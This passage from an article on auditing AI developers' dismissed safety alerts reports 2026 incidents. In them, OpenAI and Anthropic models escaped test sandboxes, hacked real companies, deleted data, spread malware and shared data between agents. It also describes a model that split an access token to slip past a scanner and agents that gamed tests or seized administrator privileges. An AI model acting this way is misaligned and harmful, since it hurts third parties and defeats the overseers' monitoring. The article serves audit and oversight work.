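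OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Tracing the incident back to those signals is enough to support "could have", but to support "should have" for June 27, OpenAI would need to know what else its responders were seeing at the time.

One hint is a remark by an OpenAI staff member, quoted in Time and cited by Blumenthal, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This could count for or against the responders. If earlier incidents had ended harmlessly, it's understandable that staff were relaxed about another one, but each was also evidence that the sandbox didn't hold.

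### The data that would settle it

The most useful record would list every alert that OpenAI traced to a test over the past year, with what responders found, whether they stopped the run, and what happened next. An auditor could then recheck a random sample of the cases where the run continued. Counting every real problem in that sample, not just break-ins at other companies, would give a much steadier estimate than a single disaster can.

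In their letters, members of Congress ask for only part of this. Casar asks how many times models reached the internet without permission and how many times internally deployed models acted outside their authorized boundaries. Those figures would show how common the behavior was but not how often staff saw it and took no action. Blumenthal asks for a list of every incident in which agents escaped containment and did something unauthorized, which would add to the numerator. Neither asks about the alerts that staff were right to ignore. OpenAI's later search of its stored runs might supply some of the missing cases.

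To calculate a miss rate, the auditor would also need the warnings that staff handled well. In July 2026, OpenAI described such a case, involving an internal model that had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture. Staff noticed unwanted behavior during limited use, paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, and restored access only after strengthening the safeguards. An auditor tracing back from the Hugging Face break-in would never find this case, because the staff's response worked.

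If the full records are unavailable, an auditor can still run the same trace-back on tests that ended uneventfully. Suppose the auditor finds earlier warnings for 18 of 20 tests that ended in an incident. That sounds damning, but suppose an equally thorough search also finds warnings for 12 of 20 uneventful tests. If 1% of all tests end in an incident, the chance of one after a warning is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.6} \approx 1.5\%$$

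A warning of that kind barely changes the odds of an incident, even though nearly every incident had one. If the auditor had found warnings for only 1 of the 20 uneventful tests, the chance of an incident after a warning would be about 15%, and staff would find it much harder to justify ignoring one. The comparison works only if the auditor searches for warnings as thoroughly in the uneventful tests as in the incidents, which takes discipline when nothing went wrong.

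## Searching old test records again

A trace-back starts from a known incident. A developer's files may also hold incidents that nobody knows about, because no one read the relevant test records. In a *rescan*, the developer searches its stored records again with a better detector or a new question.

Many of the problems a new search finds will never have been flagged, so they aren't triage errors. The auditor should still check each one against the old alerts. If a monitor flagged the same record and a reviewer closed the alert, the dismissal was a false negative.

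Anthropic has disclosed some mistakes of this kind. Its models learn partly from simulated tasks called training environments. Automated monitors flag environments that are broken or that reward cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It did not say how often reviewers wrongly dismissed flags, but it could find out by running its newer monitors over the dismissed ones.

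### A cheap filter, then a careful review

A large developer stores far more transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) than people could read, so a rescan usually has two stages. First, a filter that needs little compute runs over every transcript and flags those with a simple sign of trouble, such as a web address in a test that was supposed to be offline. Then a more careful reviewer, a person or an AI model, reads only the flagged transcripts.

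The filter should flag too much rather than too little, because a reviewer can discard a false alarm but will never see a record the filter didn't flag. As in triage, the detection rates multiply, so if the filter flags 90% of the real problems and the reviewer recognizes 80% of those, together they find 72%.

The results of a search depend heavily on which sign the filter looks for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of old ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether the model had caused it. One user had asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user wrote back that all the data was gone.

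Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. That makes them a good place to look for unfamiliar problems, but a poor basis for counting them. Suppose a tenth of all conversations show a worsening mood. At twice the usual rate, they would contain only

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 18\%$$

of the violations, and a search limited to them would miss the other 82%.

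Search results also depend on which model reviews the records. Sheahan tested several models as judges on conversations that human experts had labeled. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, which was released only about a year before GPT-5. The newer judges caught more real problems without raising too many false alarms, so an archive that a developer searched in 2025 without finding anything may be worth searching again with a newer model.

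### Anthropic's searches in 2026

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That day, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that Claude had been online, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and the three affected organizations. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so without the review the incidents might never have been discovered.

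Those three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It did not give the sample's size, but a random 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six runs ($1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$).

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could publish quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. When it scanned the missed transcripts, it found a fourth incident, from January.

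| Model | When Anthropic found it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | Uploaded malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after realizing that the target was real |
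| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | August | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic also ran new monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside.

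After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from training. A filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person more than 75 years of full-time work at one minute each.

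Anthropic reported on September 9 that the search had found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That result doesn't rule out less serious incidents. A developer that announces the results of a rescan should report how many incidents it found below its severity threshold as well as above it.

### How much the September result proves

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. The agents missed the fourth because they never searched the transcripts that contained it, not because anyone misread the evidence. The true detection rate may be lower than 75%, because any incident that remains undiscovered is not counted in the total.

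In September, Anthropic found all four. That is encouraging, but four is a small number. If a search detects each incident with probability $r$, the chance of finding all four is $r^4$. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the cutoff for a standard 95% interval, gives

$$r^4 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 40\%$$

A search that misses more than half of all incidents could therefore have found these four by luck.

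Even a lower limit of 40% may be too high, because the test was not independent. Anthropic designed the September search after finding all four incidents, and the search filtered for internet access, which all four had in common. A fairer test would hide one known incident from the search's designers and check whether their search finds it.

Finding no new incidents is also evidence. If the search detects 40% of incidents and there were six others, the chance of missing all six would be $0.6^6$, or about 5%, so there are probably no more than five. But the detection rate could be much lower for unfamiliar kinds of incident, perhaps one in which a model did harm without leaving a web address in the transcript. At a detection rate of 10%, the search would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 28 such incidents.

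The biggest gap is that Claude reviewed only what the filter had flagged, leaving the other 98% of the archive, about 472 million transcripts, unread at the second stage. The obvious missing check is an elusion sample, meaning a random sample of those unread transcripts. Even if reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 472,000 incidents.

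A sample of that size would help estimate how often milder misbehavior slipped past the filter. To look for rare break-ins, Anthropic could have Claude read every unflagged transcript from the riskiest tests. The 141,006 runs in the July search are less than 2% of the number Claude has already reviewed, so this would add little to the cost.

People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, because a model's account of events can mislead an automated reviewer. Reading the outputs a grader flagged reveals its false alarms but not the problems it missed. When Anthropic used AI graders to analyze the incidents in more depth, its staff read through flagged outputs but couldn't verify everything.

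Another way to measure detection is to plant test cases in the archive. Anthropic has already built simulated versions of the break-ins, including a misconfigured hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic could hide 100 transcripts of this kind among ordinary records, disguised so that the search couldn't identify them as simulations. If the search found 90, its detection rate for such cases would be between about 82% and 95%. This would be far more informative than four real incidents, though only for the kinds of harm Anthropic thought to simulate.

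### OpenAI's review of old training runs

OpenAI searched millions of archived training and evaluation runs to investigate how its models had come to behave as they did at Hugging Face. It first made its monitors better at recognizing the relevant behavior, using what investigators had learned. The search covered the models' written reasoning, actions and final answers.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original into its answer and received a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time.

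This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A single count of all unauthorized messages would not have shown this increase.

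One of the most useful findings came from OpenAI's stored test results and required no new monitor. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks from ordinary test scores before the incident. In future rescans, a long run on a task that no model has solved would be a good reason to read the transcript.

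OpenAI's improved monitors were very good at flagging activity related to the incident, but Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cautions that a monitor that can detect a problem in one record may not raise useful alerts across millions. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms across 10 million runs. At half an hour each, people would need 5,000 hours to review them. A team rescanning old records could spread this work over several months or give most of it to another model, but staff deciding whether to stop a live test could not.

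### OpenAI's search for affected websites

OpenAI also had to find out what else its agents had done on other people's systems. In early August, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that the company and outside experts were examining logs from earlier in the year. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties that its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or harmed a site. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the review had been slower than the company wanted. OpenAI pointed out that a notification doesn't necessarily mean there was a significant security incident.

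OpenAI has published fewer cases than the number of notifications it has sent. In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under a new disclosure framework. By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four cases it added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September.

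A late disclosure can come from slow detection, slow reporting or both. An auditor should therefore record when the event happened, when someone at the company recognized it and when the company notified those affected. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, but that wouldn't help if staff knew about the problem and took weeks to report it.

In one of the June cases, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. At the time, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, and it didn't consistently treat the behavior as a problem. The case doesn't fit neatly into either category of miss. The record was not entirely unread, because the grader had examined the output, but apparently nobody had considered a warning and rejected it. An auditor should count records that an automated grader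 passed as a separate category.

The 19 published cases don't show how many incidents OpenAI found, because the company decides which ones to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes one that it left out. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but hadn't disclosed it, because it considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company then acknowledged that it needed standards for deciding when to publish. An auditor who compared only public lists would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI missed the wiki incident.

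Outside discoveries like this could serve as an independent check on a developer's search. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Some of the evidence came from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting the same campus news page tens of thousands of times. The agents had also written their queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

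OpenAI could check how many of the 12 sites were already on its internal list before Fortune's report. If 9 were, its search would have found an estimated 75% of such sites, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. This estimate would apply only to activity that leaves public traces, which may also be the easiest for the company to find. It would still be a better test than searching again for incidents the searchers already knew about.

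### Replaying old cases

A developer can recreate the situation and run the model again with new safeguards, rather than search old records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test with the internal model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture and whose access OpenAI had paused after seeing unwanted behavior.

In one session, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognize it, then rejoined them. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause it. A first-stage filter that checks one action at a time could also miss this kind of workaround.

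OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

In one of the misses, the model tried to get into other OpenAI employees' computing environments without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both caused little harm, partly by luck. If OpenAI rated them as minor because of the outcome, the ratings may understate the risk, since the same behavior from a more capable model could cause a serious incident. The ratings are themselves dismissals, so they are worth rechecking in an audit.

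OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its behavior varies and the recreated environment is imperfect. If a replay goes smoothly, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may not have misbehaved that time. The developer should therefore replay each case many times, with and without the safeguard, and report the number of attempts. OpenAI published no counts, so its result is reassuring about a few known cases but can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

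### What a developer has to keep

A developer can search old test records again only if it has kept them. Anthropic found the January incident in August, at least six months after it happened. If the company had deleted test transcripts after six months, the transcript of that incident would have been gone.

Auditors need the raw transcripts as well as the alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not protect the platforms on which about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging. A search of the alert log would have found nothing, however dangerous some of the 133 million exchanges were. An auditor could find any dangerous exchanges only by searching the transcripts.

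To make those transcripts easy to find, the developer needs an inventory of every place where it stores test records, with the date, model version and organization that ran each test. The inventory should also record whether each test actually had internet access. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it was offline, so an inventory based on what the designers intended would have listed those tests as safe to skip.

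Outside organizations may hold some of the records. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's count of four doesn't include that case. A contract with an outside tester should specify how long the tester will keep its records and whether the developer can search them.

Keeping old model versions is also useful, because a transcript contains only one of the many ways a run could have gone. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript. Without that version of the model, a reviewer would probably have overestimated the model's judgment from the original run.

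Privacy limits what a developer can keep and search, especially when the records come from users. Sheahan's search included only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may differ from those who don't, so the rate of problems in the searchable conversations may not match the rate across all users.

Removing personal details can also make it harder to help the people affected. OpenAI discovered that its agents had posted 53 images to image-hosting sites. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, and OpenAI had removed the account details before using them as training data. That protected the users' identities, but OpenAI now says it can't link the images back to their accounts. Keeping the link would have been risky too, since agents that could post the images might also have been able to post the names.

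Test records seem easier to keep because the people and companies in them are usually fictional. But after a break-in, they can contain real passwords and customer data. Deleting those transcripts would destroy the evidence, so the developer should restrict access to the originals and give most reviewers copies with the stolen data removed.

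## Judging whether a dismissal was a mistake

A reasonable decision can still produce a false negative. Suppose that triage dismisses 100 concerns, each with a 1% chance of being serious given everything anyone could know at the time. About one of them will probably turn out to be serious, even if all 100 decisions were sensible. An auditor who sees only that one will be tempted to call that dismissal a blunder. Conversely, if someone closes an alarming report without reading it and it turns out to be a false alarm, the outcome won't reveal that the decision was bad.

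### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

The best-known experiments on hindsight date from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage, each with a different outcome added at the end.

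Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely. This effect, called *hindsight bias*, averaged 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who had read of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from their defeats. Similarly, an auditor who knows about a break-in will easily find the one alarming sentence in a long, otherwise routine ticket.

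Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed what others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. This third task closely resembles an auditor's, which is to work out what a reasonable person would have thought before the incident.

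FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, also covered depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe the same data. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and an auditor shouldn't simply subtract 10 points from every reviewer's estimate.

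Knowing the outcome can also distort judgments of a decision when the odds are not in dispute, an effect called *outcome bias*. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

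Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their study whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, although all seven had done so.

The evidence for outcome bias has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought they should consider the outcome. Only 44 thought they shouldn't, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. An audit therefore needs an explicit rule that outcomes don't count toward the quality of a decision, and it can't rely on reviewers' willpower to enforce that rule.

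Baron and Hershey point out, however, that outcomes can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a developer kept no record of why it dismissed concerns, a run of bad outcomes is a good reason to suspect bad decisions. An auditor should give outcomes less weight as the concern log becomes more complete.

### Four verdicts

For each dismissal, reviewers should ask whether the problem was real and whether dismissing it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew or could easily have checked. The two answers together lead to one of four verdicts.

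A dismissal was *wrong on the evidence available then* if the file already justified action, or if the decider skipped an obvious check. It was *reasonable then but overtaken* if it made sense at the time, but later evidence or a change in the model or its safeguards showed that the problem was real. It is *still right* if it was reasonable and nothing since has undermined it. It is *undecidable* if too little evidence survives to tell.

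In the invented example from earlier, the developer's triage escalated 60 real problems and dismissed 900 concerns, and the auditor rechecked 300 of the 900 and found 6 real problems. The auditor might also be unable to settle 20 of the 300, perhaps because the model version no longer exists.

| Verdict | Dismissals | Real problems among them | What the count helps measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the evidence available then | 10 | 4 | How well triage decides |
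| Reasonable then but overtaken | 2 | 2 | How quickly dismissals go out of date |
| Still right | 268 | 0 | How many concerns can stay closed |
| Undecidable | 20 | Unknown | How good the records are |
| Total | 300 | At least 6 | |

The miss rate depends only on whether the problems were real, so it includes the two that were reasonable to dismiss and is still 23%. The share of bad decisions is 10 in 300, or about 3%. Those 10 include six careless dismissals that did no harm because the problems turned out not to be real. Leaving these six out would treat lucky decisions as good ones, and adding them to the miss rate would count problems that never existed.

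The undecidable cases could affect the miss rate more than all the others. If all 20 were real, the sample would contain 26 real problems and the whole pile of dismissed concerns about 78, for a miss rate of 78 in 138, or 57%. Dropping them from the sample would give 24%, but this assumes that concerns with poor records are as likely to be real as the rest. An auditor should publish the range from 23%, if none were real, to 57%, if all were, and then add the uncertainty from sampling.

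Reviewers can sometimes tell that a dismissal was a miss but not whether the decision was a mistake given what was known at the time. For example, OpenAI's June 27 alert should count toward a miss rate, but outsiders can't determine whether the decision to dismiss it was a mistake.

### How breast-screening programs check their misses

Radiologists have faced the same difficulty for decades. Some women get a normal result from a screening mammogram and then learn they have breast cancer before their next one is due. Doctors call these *interval cancers*, and many screening programs recheck the earlier mammogram to see whether the cancer was already visible.

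*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviews studies of these audits. Radiologists usually call a cancer "missed" if it was visible on the earlier mammogram and a reader overlooked or misinterpreted it. If they find only a subtle abnormality that probably wouldn't have justified calling the woman back, they classify the cancer as "minimal signs". In many other cases, they see nothing on the earlier image even when they know where to look. A missed cancer corresponds to a dismissal that was wrong on the evidence available then, and minimal signs are the closest match to a dismissal that was reasonable then but that later evidence showed to be wrong.

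The share that reviewers called missed ranged from 13.6% to 35%, and was 20% to 25% in most studies. But it depends heavily on what the reviewers know. In one of the studies, led by Ciatto, six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. Twenty came from women who later had interval cancers, and the other 80 were normal.

| What the radiologists knew | Missed, on average | Range across radiologists | Minimal signs, on average |
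|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the interval cancers | 24% | 10% to 40% | 6% |
| That they were reviewing interval cancers | 33% | 20% to 55% | 10% |
| What the later diagnostic images showed | 42% | 35% to 50% | 20% |

As the radiologists received more information, the share of cancers they called missed rose from about a quarter to more than two fifths, although the images were the same. These figures are rough because there were only 20 cancers. The radiologists also did the three readings in the same order, so part of the increase could come from seeing the images again. Even so, the odds of finding a missed cancer or minimal signs were nearly four times as high with full information as with none.

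The radiologists' totals were also closer together when they had full information. In a safety audit, similar agreement might be mistaken for reliable judgment, when the reviewers may have agreed because they had all seen the answer.

Even 24% might overstate ordinary performance. A fifth of the images in the study showed a breast that later proved to have cancer, whereas routine screening finds cancer in roughly 1% of women or fewer. Radiologists who know they are in a study may also look harder than on a normal working day. An auditor has the same problem if they give a reviewer 20 carefully prepared files when the original decider had to get through 200 in an afternoon.

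Reviewers with full information can still be careful about assigning blame. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020) describe a review of 1,225 women in Norway whose cancers were found at a screening two years after a previous one. Panels of five radiologists, who had the diagnostic images and laboratory reports, classified 22% of the cancers as missed and 32% as minimal signs. They saw nothing on the earlier mammogram in the other 46%.

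Something was visible in hindsight in 54% of cases, but the panels thought fewer than half of those should have led to a recall. An auditor who counts every dismissal where there were signs of a problem could easily report more than twice as many bad decisions as one who counts only those where the signs justified action.

Hovda and colleagues also distinguish cancers that radiologists never noticed from those they noticed but didn't find suspicious enough. Safety auditors similarly need to distinguish unread records from dismissed concerns. Because these reviews start from women known to have cancer, they have the same limits as a trace-back.

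### Setting up a fair review

A blind recheck already hides the original decision from reviewers. Hiding the outcome too is the most important safeguard for judging that decision fairly. Someone outside the review should prepare each file as it stood on the day of the dismissal, without later messages or incident names. Some cases will be too well known to disguise, so reviewers should say when they recognize one, and the auditor can then report those verdicts separately.

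The mix should again include escalated concerns, along with dismissals that proved harmless. For each file, the reviewers say whether they would escalate or dismiss the concern. Suppose they would escalate 70% of the dismissed concerns that later proved real. Whether this reflects badly on the original deciders depends on what share of the harmless ones the reviewers would also escalate. If it is 60%, the reviewers could barely tell the two groups apart from the files, and they are mostly just more cautious than the original deciders. If it is only 10%, the real problems probably did stand out at the time.

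Reviewers should learn what happened only after recording those answers. Radiologists already work in this order. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each screening image before the diagnostic one to limit hindsight bias. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a stricter version, in which five radiologists scored earlier images without knowing the diagnosis. Of these images, 110 came from women later diagnosed with cancer. In 53 of those cases, all five had scored the image as normal, and they accepted that result without looking again. They discussed the other 57 with full information. This is a fair way to judge the original readers, but a safety audit would still have to investigate cases like those 53, because a problem can be real even if nobody could have recognized it from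 the file.

At least two people should judge each file independently, and the auditor should measure how often they agree. Simple percentages are misleading when mistakes are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 dismissals and each call 10 of them wrong:

| | Reviewer B: wrong | Reviewer B: not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: not wrong | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 files, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked 10 files at random would agree on about 82, because they would both leave most files alone ($0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

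$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.44 here because the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 15 dismissals that either of them called wrong. If each had called half of the dismissals wrong and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa depends so much on how common mistakes are that the auditor should publish the full table alongside it. A low kappa usually means the reviewers need a clearer standard for what counts as reasonable, and a third person can then settle the disputed files.

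Kappa measures agreement, so two reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If both know that a dismissed concern led to a disaster, they may agree perfectly because they share a hindsight bias.

The people who made the original decisions shouldn't judge them, though they can answer factual questions once the reviewers have recorded their first verdicts. In Norway, radiologists from two screening centers reviewed each other's images together with an independent colleague. Two companies could do something similar if they could agree on confidentiality. It is less clear how much independence adds to blinding. In an Italian study of 103 interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter include, an outside panel classified 18.4% as missed and an internal panel 17.4%. Both panels worked blind, with normal images mixed in. These figures suggest that a developer who can adopt only one safeguard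 should hide the outcome from reviewers. But independence may matter more in an AI company, because a product launch may depend on the verdict, which is rarely true for radiologists.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Reviewers can also misjudge what kind of problem they have found. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic first reported break-ins during its cybersecurity tests and described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. A misconfigured test had left Claude connected to the internet, and Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after investigating the three reported incidents more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models' behavior was also misaligned.

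The July diagnosis relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. The later investigation tested whether believing this explained its behavior. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not behave much differently, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If believing the environment was simulated had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have changed the model's behavior more.

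Anthropic also ran something like a blinded review. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results the model had received during the incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system, so the evidence was fairly easy to interpret correctly for a model that wasn't already in the middle of the task.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had sometimes responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated. When questioned afterward, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that its statements may have been more confident than its internal state, but the company calls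 this evidence weak.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorized made the model significantly less likely to continue. Calling both cases "a mistaken belief in the simulation" would have hidden this difference, which matters for deciding what to fix.

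Under the verdict scheme, the July diagnosis was partly overtaken, because the experiments came later. But its confidence was wrong on the evidence available then. Anthropic already had tests showing that models don't always reveal their thinking in their written reasoning, and it now says it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic was right to disclose the incidents quickly, but it could have called the cause undecided when it did.

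The new diagnosis adds to the old one. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Better isolation would address that operational failure, but the misalignment calls for changes to training and pre-release testing, which a company that stopped at the first diagnosis would have missed.

Anthropic's investigators knew about the harm when they began, so hindsight could have biased them too. The restarts partly guard against this because they measure what the model does when the evidence changes, rather than how bad its reasoning looks to someone who knows the outcome. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR access to its staff and a wide range of transcripts for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

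### The Tumbler Ridge account

A dismissal can be a mistake even when staff follow the rule correctly, because the rule itself may be wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over violent content. Staff considered referring it to the Canadian police, and some reportedly wanted to, but the company decided that the account didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its referral criteria and said it would have referred the account under the new ones.

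An auditor should first establish whether the decision broke the old rule. That requires the conversations, whatever else staff knew about the user, and the exact wording of the rule in June 2025. If the conversations showed a credible and imminent plan, the decision broke the rule, and OpenAI needs better training or supervision. If they showed violent thoughts but no sign of an imminent attack, the decision followed the rule, and any mistake lay in the threshold. The internal disagreement is useful evidence because it predates the shooting and so wasn't a product of hindsight, but it shows only that the case was arguable.

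OpenAI's change of threshold doesn't prove that the old one was unreasonable. The company changed it after a terrible outcome, when outcome bias is likely to be strongest. It's also unsurprising that the new criteria would catch this account, since OpenAI presumably had it in mind when it wrote them.

To judge the old threshold, an auditor would have to look at all the accounts that weren't referred under it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and would refer 20 of them to the police under the old rule and 120 under the new one. The auditor would need to know how many of the extra 100 people were dangerous. If 10 were, the old threshold was probably much too high. If only one was, the police would have to investigate 99 harmless people to find that one. Some of the 99 might have been writing fiction, and others might have been in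 distress and would stop confiding in anyone if they expected a visit from the police. The new rule could still be worth it, given what a single attack can do, but the shooting alone doesn't show that it is.

If the account pointed to a real danger in June 2025, the dismissal counts toward the miss rate whether or not it followed the rule. The auditor should record separately whether the decision followed the rule and whether the rule was sound. Otherwise, a company could set its threshold so high that it never referred anyone and still get a perfect score for following its own policy.

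## Security reports that were closed and later proved serious

Software vendors also apply a threshold when someone reports a security flaw. They decide whether the flaw is serious enough to fix quickly, and close many of the reports that fall below that threshold. Because many bug reports are public and attackers sometimes prove a vendor wrong, researchers have been able to count some of the mistakes.

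### What closing a report means

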